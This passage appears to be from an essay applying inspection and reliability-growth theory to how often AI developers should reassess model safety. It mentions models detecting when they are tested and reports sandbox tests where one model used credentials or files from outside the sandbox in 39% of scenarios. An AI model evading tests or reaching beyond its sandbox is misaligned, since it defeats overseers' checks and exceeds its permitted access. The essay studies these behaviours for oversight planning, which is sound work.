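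A developer can allow for measurement error by acting early. If a model's true horizon might be 2.3 times the measured one, as ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests, the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches 1/2.3 of the danger level. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, that point comes about 126 days before the measured horizon reaches the danger level. Someone still has to decide what level is dangerous.

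### The cost of the worst failures

A hospital can estimate the cost of a failed pump, although the staff at Hope Hospital found it hard. The cost formulas use only the average harm from a failure. For some kinds of AI failure, that average depends almost entirely on how bad the worst failures could be.

Suppose that the chance of an incident doing more than x million dollars of harm is 1/√x, for any x above 1. One incident in ten then does more than $100 million of harm, and one in a hundred more than $10 billion. If no incident can do more than M million dollars of harm, the average in millions is

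1 + ∫₁ᴹ x^(−1/2) dx = 2·√M − 1

Raising the ceiling from $1 billion to $1 trillion raises the average from about $62 million to about $2 billion, or 32 times as much. Under the square-root rule, that would cut a 180-day interval to about 32 days. With no ceiling, the average is infinite and the formula gives no interval. Records of ordinary incidents would not show where the ceiling is.

The harm may also grow with capability. If both the hazard and the average harm double every 105 days, their product doubles every 52.5 days, and the least-cost interval halves every 105 days instead of every 210.

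A risk limit doesn't require the developer to put a price on harm, which is one reason it suits aircraft and nuclear plants. The developer must still choose an acceptable probability of failure, and that choice should depend on how much harm a failure could do. After an unrecoverable catastrophe, there are no later cycles to make up the loss, so a low average cost over many cycles offers little reassurance.

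### Tests that detect less

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test may reveal fewer faults in a newer model than in an older one. Benchmarks also can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one when most models score near the maximum. METR noted that this was happening to Anthropic's benchmarks.

Suppose a developer reassesses its model every 180 days with tests that detect 90% of faults. By the exposure formula, a fault goes unnoticed for 180·(1/0.9 − 1/2) = 110 days on average. If the detection probability then falls to 50%, the average rises to 90·(1/0.5 − 1/2) = 135 days even if the developer reassesses twice as often, every 90 days. To get back to 110 days, it would have to reassess every 73 days.

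The developer might not notice the change, because a test that misses more faults produces more clean results. Under a rule like Cadence's, where each clean result lengthens the gap before the next check, these results would also lead to fewer checks. Planting known faults in test versions of a model can expose some of the decline in the test's ability to find faults, provided the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

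### Planning for a hazard nobody knows

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's inspection method and Keller's both allow the hazard to rise over time, and the dates in the 105-day example come from Keller's formula. Growth in capability therefore does not by itself make these models unusable. A developer with a reliable forecast of the hazard could use them until the intervals between assessments became shorter than the time an assessment takes.

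For an owner with no forecast, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution, the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost. As a simple example, suppose a model will be in service for 360 days, one fault may arise at any time, and any check after that is certain to find it. Each check costs as much as 20 days of an undetected fault.

A fault that arises at the start lasts for the whole first gap, so the loss is that gap plus one check. If it arises just after the first check, the loss is the second gap plus two checks. To make these two losses equal, the second gap must be 20 days shorter than the first, and each later gap 20 days shorter again. The best schedule of this kind has gaps of 110, 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 days. Whenever the fault arises, the loss is at most equivalent to 130 days of an undetected fault. The best evenly spaced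 schedule, with checks every 90 days, has a worst case of 170 days.

The gaps shrink because the developer has already paid for more checks by the time a late fault arises, so they would shrink in the same way even if the hazard were falling. The schedule also requires a retirement date for the model, since the cost of checks would otherwise grow without limit. Its last four gaps are too short for an eleven-week assessment. The schedule ignores anything a developer knows about the hazard, but it is a useful comparison for a developer that doubts its own forecasts.

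### Updating the estimate

A developer with only a rough estimate of the fault rate can start with that and revise it after each reassessment. Suppose its first estimate is 0.5 faults a year, and it gives this the same weight as two years of records containing one fault. If the hazard is constant and the next year brings no faults, the developer has in effect seen one fault in three years. Its estimate falls to 0.33 a year, and the least-cost interval grows by 22%.

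If the hazard instead doubles every 105 days, it rises 11-fold during the year, and the year carries as much risk as 4.2 years at the original hazard. A year without faults therefore lowers the estimate of the original hazard to 1/(2 + 4.2) = 0.16 a year. Today's hazard is 11 times that, or about 1.8 a year, more than three times the first estimate. The best interval drops from 180 days to 95. Without the year's clean results, it would have dropped to 54.

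The clean results are therefore useful, but they do not justify waiting longer than before. The calculation also assumes that the growth rate is correct and that the reassessments would have found any fault. If the tests missed half of the faults, the clean year would be weaker evidence.

Growth forecasts also need updating, sometimes within two months. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being below roughly 40 hours. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra considered her prediction much too conservative. Mowshowitz notes that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

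A developer that sets its growth assumption once a year could thus be relying on a poor assumption within two months. It can update the assumption whenever a new model appears, which takes much less work than a full reassessment. If the new model's capability is well above the forecast, the developer can bring the next reassessment forward.

### When fixes lower the risk

The growing-hazard example leaves out the developer's efforts to make its models safer. A separate branch of engineering theory, called reliability growth, covers products that become more reliable as their makers find and fix faults.

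In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, studied the failures of several kinds of equipment during development. He plotted total failures per hour of operation against total hours of operation, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line, so the average failure rate over the first t hours was roughly proportional to t^(−α). The exponent α measures how quickly the equipment improves.

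Suppose a machine fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of testing, an average of 0.02 failures an hour, and α is 0.4. After 10,000 hours, the average will be 0.02·10^(−0.4), or about 0.008. The current failure rate is (1 − α) times that, or about 0.005 an hour, because the average includes the early hours, when failures were more frequent.

Larry Crow, working for the US Army, turned Duane's line into a statistical model in 1974. In Crow's version, the expected number of failures by time t is λ·t^β, where β equals 1 − α. If β is below 1, failures become rarer, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent. With n failures at times t₁, t₂ and so on during a test of length T, the estimate is

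β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

If a 1,000-hour test has failures after 10, 40, 150 and 500 hours, β is 4/10.4, or about 0.38. The current failure rate is then β·n/T, or about 0.0015 an hour, compared with an average of 0.004 over the whole test. With only four failures, the 95% confidence interval for β is wide, from about 0.10 to 0.84, but all of it is below 1, so the machine is probably improving.

A falling hazard lengthens the least-cost interval. When α is 0.4, ten times as much testing reduces the hazard by 60% and makes the interval about 1.6 times as long. The improvement comes from finding and removing the causes of failures, so a team should not expect it if it tests without fixing anything or keeps adding new parts with their own faults.

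AI models can become safer in the same way. Anthropic tested successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate fell to 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, while capability rose.

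If the hazard were proportional to capability multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour, and capability doubled every 105 days, the drop from 39% to 3.3% would offset about 374 days of growth. The drop from 3.3% to 3.1% would offset only nine days, and is small enough to be chance. A single successful fix can therefore offset about a year of capability growth, but the developer needs to keep finding fixes of that size.

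Three results are too few to fit Duane's line. The models also differ in more than their fixes, since Opus and Mythos are separate families. The sandbox results cover only one kind of misbehaviour under test conditions, and the hazard from other kinds, such as helping someone make a weapon, could rise meanwhile. A developer should therefore estimate a separate trend for each safety claim and schedule the most frequent reassessments for the claims whose hazard is rising fastest. If the sandbox results kept improving, it could check claims about sandbox-breaking less often without relaxing the schedule for the rest.
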